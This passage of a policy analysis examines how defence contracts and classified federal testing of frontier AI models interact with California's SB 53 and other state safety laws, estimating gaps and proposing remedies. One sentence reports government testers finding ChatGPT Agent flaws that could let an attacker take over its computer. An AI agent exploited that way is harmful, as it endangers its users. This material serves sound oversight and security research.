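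It is also unclear whether the Pentagon was demanding only a change in contract wording. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, argues that Anthropic would have had to create new Claude models that would take part in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Özden compares this to *303 Creative v. Elenis*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. Lin, by contrast, described the limits on defence work as purely contractual. If Özden is right, accepting the Pentagon's terms would have meant retraining the model, and a developer would have to check whether its framework allowed that, which it would not have to do for an edit to a usage policy.

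### What other developers accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI had the same kind of Pentagon agreement as Anthropic from the summer of 2025. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that other model-makers, unlike Anthropic, accepted the "all lawful use" standard. Because of Hegseth's January order, any later defence contract should contain similar wording. The order binds only the Defense Department. But NSPM-11, the president's June memorandum, pushes intelligence agencies in the same direction by telling them not to depend on AI that a company can disable.

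Less is known about what each company got in return. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon around the time the government broke with Anthropic. In an internal message that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was writing about a rival within hours of losing a customer, so this is weak evidence about how well the safeguard works. If OpenAI did keep technical controls over the model, they may be more useful than Anthropic's two contract terms, which Anthropic could not enforce or even monitor.

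A developer's promise to allow all lawful uses does not by itself create a strict conflict with SB 53. That conflict would arise if the department ordered the developer to remove a safeguard promised in its framework. It is not publicly known whether the department has given OpenAI, Google or xAI such an order.

Henderson thought the pressure would spread, writing that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) similarly concluded that the dispute had served as a warning to the industry. Some employees disagreed with the government's direction, and possibly with their companies' as well. A group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. SB 53's whistleblower rules would not protect staff who objected only to a usage policy.

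If a defence contract leads a developer to amend its framework, outsiders can at least compare the published versions. SB 53 does not give them the same access to a usage policy written for one customer. A developer that made no commitments about its government models in its framework would have nothing to amend.

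## Is classified testing taking the place of public safety duties?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned models that the government had already bought. Since June 2026, security agencies have had a process for testing models before anyone buys them, under rules the White House has not published. This testing does not cancel any duty under the state laws, but it can produce the best evidence about a model's hacking ability and keep that evidence out of the developer's public reports. Several proposals in Congress would remove the state duties.

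### What the June 2026 order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a process with four steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
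2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA and White House officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

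The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer for it. Government access comes with terms on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure. The order also says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

The order improves on the state laws in one respect, because its benchmark measures what a model can do, whereas the states count the computing power used to train it. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The order's wording would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking, although the state laws would require the model's developer to assess that risk.

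The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House also withheld the framework itself, which is unclassified.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download,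 even though developers cannot take them back after release.

A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Stan (2026) reported on 9 September in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The White House had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. It appears not to have released the framework since.

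### How voluntary the process is

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos. The Brennan Center described the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable. In practice, they cut off everyone's access to the models, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Fable was publicly available again by December.

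On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. An earlier Just Security analysis argued that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme that lacked a basis in statute. That may be correct about a formal permit, but the government did not need one. It used export controls, which already had a statutory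 basis, against Anthropic, and OpenAI agreed to a request. When a company agrees, there is no dispute for a court to rule on, as the phone companies' early cooperation with the NSA showed.

The administration's concern was reasonable, since Mythos had shown unusual hacking ability, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that acting against the model may have been legitimate. In both episodes, officials also held back a model they considered dangerous, which the California, New York and Illinois laws cannot do. But nobody outside the process can tell whether the officials applied the same standard to both companies, or any standard at all.

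### CAISI and its British counterpart

Civilian testers were doing this work before the order. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and many of the other leading developers signed up in 2026. The institute cites these agreements as proof that the government can get the access it needs without coercion.

CAISI's tests have sometimes led to public findings. In 2025 the agency found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed them within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same product's safeguards against biological misuse, with access to information that OpenAI does not make public. So a developer can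 share private information with outside testers and still tell its customers what they found.

Executive Order 14409 gives this civilian work a smaller role. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge and requires them only to consult the Commerce Department through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. Axios reports that officials from several parts of the administration will carry out the reviews, so CAISI may take part. It is unclear whether CAISI will keep running separate, unclassified tests of models that the NSA has designated as covered.

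Britain's position is even less certain. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. The British government did not answer Axios' questions, and the EU declined to comment. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models, and the public would lose a tester independent of the US government. If the framework gives the institute access on condition of secrecy, testing would continue but fewer results would become public.

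### What happens to the public duties

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force when the order took effect. Classified testing affects the law's transparency report in three ways.

When the report is due depends on what the recipient does with the model. Giving it to the NSA for evaluation triggers no report, but a bank or hospital that gets it early to search its own systems for flaws is using it, which should count as deployment. On this reading, a developer owes its report when its trusted partners get the model, before the public release. A developer could try to delay the report by calling its partners evaluators, but that would be hard to defend if they relied on the model to protect working systems.

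The report summarises the risk assessments carried out under the developer's own framework, so if the framework does not mention the NSA's benchmark, the developer has a good argument that it can leave the result out. If the framework does rely on the benchmark, the developer must summarise the result or redact it and explain why. A nondisclosure agreement that forbids any mention of the test might trigger the strict-conflict clause, if the agreement counts as a contract. The duty to summarise or redact gives developers a reason to keep classified tests out of their frameworks, including tests that might be better than their own.

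The ban on misleading statements still applies. Suppose a developer's own tests suggest that a model is poor at hacking, and the NSA then finds that it can break into a type of industrial control system. The developer could stay silent about the NSA's result, but it could not keep telling the public that the risk was low. California would have trouble enforcing this, because only the developer and the agency would know about the contradiction.

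Anthropic's reporting on nuclear risk is an example of a report based on a classified test. In *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), published before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic said that it did not test for nuclear and radiological risks itself. It relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, which gave it only high-level results and guidance. Anthropic did not publish the results, so readers could learn that the agency's findings had influenced the safeguards but not how the models had performed.

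That was probably the best arrangement available, because much of what a tester would need to know about nuclear weapons is secret by law. But it also meant that the public account of one catastrophic risk relied entirely on a test that no outsider could check. For cyber risk, by contrast, developers can and do run useful tests of their own. If they began to cite the NSA's benchmark instead, public reports would become less informative without any change in the law.

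The White House framework is unlikely to qualify under the clauses that let a state accept a federal standard as equivalent to its own. The California and New York clauses cover only incident reports, while the framework, as Axios describes it, deals with access before release. Illinois's clause requires independent audits, and nothing known about the framework suggests that it includes them.

### The case for secret tests

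Some dangers are easier to find with secret tests. An intelligence agency knows of unfixed software flaws and of attack methods it has seen other governments use. It can test whether a model finds such a flaw unaided, which a public benchmark could not do without revealing the flaw to attackers. Secret questions also stay out of training data, so a high score is less likely to reflect memorised answers. A published threshold would also show developers exactly how far they could go before attracting government scrutiny.

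*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes the related argument that a government benchmark for measuring when a model has become dangerous is a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. It also argues that a mandatory system could later be built on that benchmark. If that happened, a few years of secrecy might be acceptable.

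These are good reasons to classify test questions and detailed scores, but they do not explain why the White House is withholding the framework, which is unclassified and sets out who must do what and when. Publishing those rules would not tell an attacker how to break into a system. Secrecy also favours the companies that have read the rules. Smaller developers cannot prepare for a process they have not seen, though Axios' sources thought many companies with less advanced systems would be left out of it.

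Outside experts could also check the test itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody else with the right expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and cleared staff, assess the evaluation standards. The agencies would keep the final decision. It also recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish the criteria for trusted partners, which the order leaves open.

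The proposal would take time and money, although the federation thinks this is manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. But this relationship is also a weakness, because the centres, though independent of AI developers, depend on the department that includes the NSA. They would be good at finding technical errors but less likely to object if the agency wanted a model for its own hacking operations. The order mentions requirements on "use", which could prevent this, but the terms are in the unpublished framework.

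### Proposals to replace the state laws

The federal government has also tried to displace the state laws directly. The White House fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lists a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from "varying State laws". That order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 came into force on schedule a few weeks later. Only Congress or a court can displace it, and since spring 2026 lawmakers and companies have proposed several ways for Congress to do so.

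| Proposal | Effect on state frontier laws | What would replace them | National security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order | Lawsuits against them; no direct effect | No safety duties | No special rule |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Blocked for three years, with other state laws on AI development | Federal duties that also last three years | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Blocked on transparency, audits and incident reports | Federal duties, audits and emergency orders | Lawful federal activity excluded; secret versions reported to the Commerce Department |
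| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overridden | A duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models | Unclear |
| Anthropic's proposal, October 2026 | Some overridden; Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording | A federal power to block a model after proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Unclear |

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Safety advocates considered Anthropic's proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

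Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's main frontier duties would end after three years, as would its preemption of state laws, so states could enforce their laws again unless Congress renewed both. The firm also says the frontier sections borrow heavily from recently enacted laws, so they may well include the exclusion for lawful federal activity.

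The draft would do more than SB 53 for some people on defence projects. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report a breach of any federal law on developing, deploying or operating AI, whereas California removed contractors from its bill. But the section would apparently not protect a worker who reported a danger that broke no federal law. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger even if no law was broken.

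In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but still judges it worse than nothing as written because it would displace so many other state AI laws. This objection is weaker against the narrower bill that followed in July.

### How the FRONTIER Act would treat a secret model

The hardest case under California's SB 53 is a model that a developer modifies for a defence agency under a contract that forbids any mention of it. Under SB 53, the developer can publish nothing and tell nobody. Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the developer postpone the public report while the model stayed under security restrictions, but only if it sent the report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by the time it delivered the model. The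 section containing this rule has no exception for federal contracts.

This would be an improvement, because somebody outside the defence department would know that the model existed, and an inspector could later find the document. The public might never see the document, though, because a model that only the military used would never trigger publication.

The bill has several other features that would narrow gaps in the state laws:

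- **Incidents.** Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The July 2026 hacking incidents, which SB 53 did not cover, would probably qualify.
- **Penalties.** The maximum would be $1 million per violation for each day it continued, so a month's silence could cost $30 million. SB 53 has a maximum of $1 million per violation.
- **Redactions.** A developer would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacted. SB 53 only requires it to keep one.
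- **Outside assessment.** The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months and describe any material limit on what it could see. If a developer kept a classified model from it, the report should mention the restriction.

The drawback is that oversight would move from the states to the administration that signs the defence contracts. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and both would serve a president who wants the military to adopt AI faster. State attorneys general could request incident reports and summaries of catastrophic risk, but that right would not cover the postponed reports on secret models. They could sue over breaches, but a federal lawsuit over the same breach would put theirs on hold.

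The exclusion for lawful federal activity would also remain, so developers would still not have to plan for harm that a federal agency caused lawfully. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause displacing state law is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act. It lists transparency, audits and incident reporting as the subjects states could no longer regulate. Whistleblower protection is not among them, so the California and Illinois rules for employees would probably survive, at least for reports of danger. Protection for reporting breaches of a state safety law would matter much less once the law's main duties were gone.

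The summary mentions neither the NSA nor classified testing, and the bill would leave the June order's benchmark in place. A developer could still give a model to the NSA for evaluation without having to give anyone a report, because the bill copies the states' definition of deployment. But the bill would limit the government's ability to act on the result in secret. To restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary would have to issue an emergency order that states the reasons. A first order would lapse after at most 45 days, Congress would receive a copy within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish any final order, with redactions if necessary. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground by any other route.

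That rule might have forced the government to justify its June action against Anthropic in writing. But the government could still use export controls if it said it was restricting a model to stop foreign spies from copying it, or because of a hacking risk below the bill's threshold for catastrophic risk. The bill would also do little about requests like the one to OpenAI. It would let a developer sue over an unauthorised restriction, but a company that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model has little reason to sue.

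## Which gaps are likeliest, and what would narrow them?

National security partnerships could open seven kinds of gap in the civilian rules by the end of 2028. Each gap below has two probabilities for that date: the chance that it will have happened at least once, and the chance that the public will have solid evidence of it. Events since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 count, even if they aren't public yet. The figures and the harm ranking are the author's judgement.

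The privacy record gives a rough idea of how far the two probabilities should differ. A leak that began in January 2026 would have three years to surface by the end of 2028, and one that begins now has about two. Six of the thirteen privacy cases surfaced within three years, but only two of the nine that began before 2024 did, and only one of those nine surfaced within two years. For a gap that leaves no public trace, a one-in-five chance of exposure by the end of 2028 seems about right.

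| Gap | Happens by end of 2028 | Publicly confirmed by then | Harm (1 = worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-only version comes into use without a transparency report | 85% | 50% | 5 |
| Allied governments rely on each other's unpublished tests | 65% | 20% | 6 |
| Developer withholds something because of a federal contract and does not tell the state | 60% | 10% | 3 |
| National security redactions remove all results for one class of risk | 55% | 55% | 7 |
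| Version changed for defence reaches civilian users without new tests | 25% | 10% | 2 |
| Reportable incident in government use never reaches a state | 15% | 5% | 1 |
| State accepts a federal standard that the public cannot read | 3% | 3% | 4 |

### Why these probabilities

**Government-only versions** are the most likely gap, because SB 53's definitions of deployment and substantial modification, along with its strict-conflict clause, give a developer several lawful ways to skip the report. The nearest privacy precedent is Flock's pilot with federal agencies, which ran alongside the company's ordinary service without Illinois officials knowing. The clearest current sign is Claude Gov, which has different safeguards from the commercial model and seems to have no separate report. The chance of confirming this gap is about even, because companies advertise government products and lawsuits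 expose them. The harm is moderate, since the public can still learn a good deal about what the shared weights can do from tests of the commercial version.

**Allied tests.** The state laws don't cover an ally's test results, but their exception for evaluation lets a developer give a model to a foreign laboratory without publishing anything. The closest parallel is Britain's receipt of American intercepts, because the rules for it were secret until campaigners sued. American and British testers already work together, and allied defence ministries buying the same models would probably use each other's results. Relying on a good foreign test can be safer than running a poor one at home, but some checks may never be done if each government assumes the other did them.

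**Silent reliance on a contract.** Only California's Act has a clause that lets a federal contract override it. The amended text of New York's law, from the New York State Senate, exempts only academic research and a state research consortium. The nearest precedent is Baltimore's agreement with the FBI, which led a local body to hide a device from its own state's judges. Four developers have had Pentagon agreements, and each could leave a model out of the confidential filings on internal use that California regularly requires. No developer is publicly known to have done so. The estimate stays at 60 per cent because a cautious lawyer could often find another reason to say nothing, such as a narrow reading of "substantially modified". This gap ranks third for harm because it can hide several of the others.

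**Redactions.** SB 53 lets developers redact published documents on national security grounds. Europol's refusal to publish its supervisors' second report on the SWIFT payment data is a close match from the privacy record. Anthropic's 2025 system card already left out nuclear results that a federal agency had produced, and developers could leave out cyber results too if they start to rely on the NSA's benchmark. A mostly blank report is much less likely, perhaps 10 per cent, because developers write these documents themselves and can keep them vague without redacting anything. Redaction does the least harm of the seven gaps because readers can usually see that something is missing.

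**Defence versions in civilian use.** The American laws have no rule for a model that returns to civilian use after defence work, beyond the usual report on substantial modifications. In Europe, Recital 24 of the AI Act makes the new user responsible for compliance. Phone trackers followed a similar path, with manufacturers serving military and intelligence customers before local police bought the devices under FBI secrecy terms. In the June order, the White House told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models "where appropriate". This is only a weak sign of the same pattern, since those would presumably be commercial versions, but a hospital might take the NSA's review as proof that a model was safe for its own use. Defence versions are most likely to reach civilian use through police or immigration agencies that want fewer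 refusals, because most other civilian customers have little reason to want them.

**Incidents in government use.** California's reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude Gov. The nearest precedent is the FBI's failure to report most of its own possible violations of the rules on national security letters. An incident covered by the law is still unlikely to go unreported, because few events meet the legal definition, which mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. Pho reported that even the July hacking of Hugging Face fell outside the law. There is perhaps a 70 per cent chance that a lesser failure occurs on a classified network and no state learns of it, but the law does not require developers to report such failures. This gap is the most harmful because the same fault may exist in the commercial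 model, where nobody would know to look for it.

**An unreadable federal standard.** California and New York may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own. The Illinois Act requires its agency to accept at least one: it "shall designate" a qualifying federal document, according to the Illinois General Assembly's text, although none seems to qualify yet. The precedent is Safe Harbor, which the European Commission approved, accepting American protections without establishing what limits American law placed on surveillance.

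The White House testing framework shows how hard it could be for the public to see such a document. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the unpublished text under the Freedom of Information Act. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that the first 132 pages the government released were almost entirely blank. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records covered by a narrower request, including the seven-page framework. The government claimed an exemption that protects classified information, although Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) had noted that the June order did not classify the framework.

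Even so, a state is very unlikely to accept this document, which does not seem to cover incident reports. To accept it, California and New York would have to adopt a regulation in public. New York also requires developers who follow a federal standard to copy the state on each incident report they send to Washington. This removes most of the harm in New York, but California and Illinois have no such rule.

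Congress is far more likely than a state regulator to replace state rules with federal ones. There is perhaps a 30 per cent chance that it will displace the main state duties by the end of 2028, since many drafts appeared in 2026 but few advanced. Federal rules could widen or narrow the gaps. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require developers to report secret models to the Commerce Department.

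### What to watch for

| Gap | Would confirm it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Government-only versions | A court filing or contract notice describes a version that no published report covers | Developers publish test results for their government versions |
| Allied tests | An auditor or minister says a purchase relied on another country's secret results | The ally repeats the tests itself, or both governments publish |
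| Contract reliance | A lawsuit or employee shows that a contract term kept a document from the state | Every large developer states in writing that no contract led it to withhold anything |
| Redactions | A report removes all its cyber, biological or nuclear results on security grounds | Reports keep giving results for every class through 2028 |
| Civilian use of defence versions | A police force or company uses a defence version that nobody has tested for that purpose | Developers commit in their frameworks to new tests before any transfer |
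| Incidents | An inspector describes a death or injury that state officials had never heard about | A state confirms that it received a report from government use |
| Federal standard | A state designates an unpublished document | A state rules that a secret standard cannot qualify |

If none of the confirming events has happened by 2028, that should somewhat lower the estimates for redactions and federal standards, which leave public traces, but barely change the estimate for contract reliance.

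### Six remedies and their record

California is already reconsidering its rules. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to write new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists the subjects as mandatory independent verification, auditors embedded in companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The recommendations were due on 16 November, and two days later *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight. None of the listed subjects deals directly with federal contracts, though an embedded auditor would be well placed to notice a model missing from the filings.

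A state cannot inspect a federal agency, demand classified information or single out federal contractors for extra burdens, so its legally safest rules are those that apply to every developer and every customer.

| Remedy | Gaps it would narrow | Could a state require it? | Cost to defence users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice when a developer uses an exemption | Contract reliance, government-only versions | Probably, if the question covers all customers | Very low |
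| Review by cleared officials | Incidents, redactions, contract reliance | Only with federal consent for classified material | Highest: staff time, secure rooms and wider access |
| Yearly counts | Contract reliance, redactions | Yes, from developers | Very low, unless a small number identifies a project |
| Expiry dates | Contract reliance, redactions | Yes, for the state's own exemptions | Moderate: less certainty in long contracts |
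| New tests before civilian use | Civilian use of defence versions | Yes, as a rule on civilian products | Almost none |
| Inspector reports to legislators | Most of them, slowly | Yes, for state offices and company filings | Low |

No state could easily reach allied testing by any of these means. Narrowing that gap would require an agreement between governments, or testing institutes willing to say publicly which models they have examined.

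#### Notice to the state

Duties to notify a court have a mixed record. The government's report on the NSA's misuse of phone records led the secret surveillance court to tighten control in 2009. But the report came almost three years after the court's first order, because the NSA had to recognise its mistake before it could report it. Canada's intelligence service broke its duty of candour.

A notice rule should therefore require developers to report whether any agreement led them to omit, delay or shorten a document or filing, even if they never formally invoked the strict-conflict clause. New York's regulator could ask this without new legislation, for instance in the disclosure statement that large developers must renew every two years. The penalty for failing to correct false information in that statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for such a company but enough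 that its lawyers would take the question seriously.

A confidential yes-or-no answer would reveal almost nothing to a foreign spy, because the Pentagon's agreements with the main developers are public. If federal law made even that answer secret, the developer could say it was unable to answer, and the state would learn nearly as much.

#### Review by cleared officials

Inspectors with a legal right to read secret files did well in the privacy cases because they did not need the agency's goodwill. Reviewers without that access, such as the European Ombudsman in the SWIFT case, and reviewers who lost their posts, such as members of the US privacy oversight board, achieved much less.

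A state would be in the weaker position. The federal government already grants clearances to some state security officials, and Illinois's emergency agency is also its homeland security office, so the state may be able to find a qualified reviewer. But a clearance does not entitle its holder to see a particular file. States could do more with unclassified material. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that Illinois state offices have no explicit right to unredacted audit reports. Legislators could grant that right, at least for redactions that protect trade secrets or are based on an ordinary confidentiality term.

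#### Yearly counts

Without published figures, nobody outside government could have seen that the FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data began rising again in 2025. Incomplete counts can mislead, though, as the FBI's tally of national security letters misled Congress.

California's first yearly summary, due in January 2027, will cover only incidents. From 2028, New York's must include any information its regulator considers relevant to frontier model safety, so it could include the number of documents that developers withheld or redacted on security grounds. With only five to eight large developers, a total of one or two might identify a company, so the regulator could publish a range and give legislators the exact figure. Someone would also have to check the numbers against company files, which the Illinois auditors could do from 2028.

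#### Expiry dates

An expiry date helped end the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015, but the lapse of Section 702 in 2026 had much less effect because existing surveillance orders stayed in force.

California would do better to put an expiry date on each use of its strict-conflict clause than to let the whole clause expire after, say, four years unless legislators renewed it. If the clause expired, developers would argue that existing contracts still protected them, much as the Section 702 orders stayed in force after their statute lapsed. With an expiry date on each use, a developer would have to file a withheld report after two years unless it told the state that the conflict continued. Defence customers would lose some certainty, mainly for unclassified work, because federal law would still protect classified information.

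#### New tests before civilian use

Aviation is a better precedent than privacy law. In the United States, a surplus military aircraft needs a civil airworthiness certificate before a private owner can fly it, and regulators can limit how it is used. This works partly because every aircraft has a serial number and a registered owner. A model's weights are harder to track because they can exist in many copies, and a slightly altered version may look the same to its users.

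Privacy law has a poor record of preventing data reuse, since even a court order did not keep immigration officers from getting Medicaid data it barred them from receiving. The EU's rule for military AI systems that move into civilian use has the right aim, but it relies on the new user to ensure compliance.

A state rule should require developers to test a model and publish a report before supplying it to a civilian customer, if they altered its safeguards for a different customer. The duty should fall on the developer because it knows what it changed. The rule would be hard to attack as interference with federal work, because it would apply only when the model reached a civilian customer and would treat a model altered for a bank the same as one altered for an air force. It would not stop one federal agency from passing a model to another, because a state cannot regulate that.

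#### Inspector reports to legislators

Congress ordered a review of national security letters that ended the FBI's use of exigent letters, the best result of any remedy in the surveillance cases. California's audit of licence-plate readers had less effect because neither of the bills that followed became law.

State legislators could order a review of how the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general handle developers' filings, including whether anyone compares them with public contract records. Legislators would need to write access to the filings into law. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), lets the two offices pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, but that provision does not mention the summaries of internal-use risk. An omitted defence model would be hardest to spot in those summaries. New York's regulator may share both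 incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk with other government bodies.

Only Congress can send inspectors into the defence agencies themselves. The Pentagon's inspector general could ask each year which safeguards the department had told developers to remove, and whether anyone had reported the resulting incidents. Defence users would have to keep records and answer questions, as they already do for other programmes. The inspectors already hold clearances, so the review would not give anyone new access to secrets.
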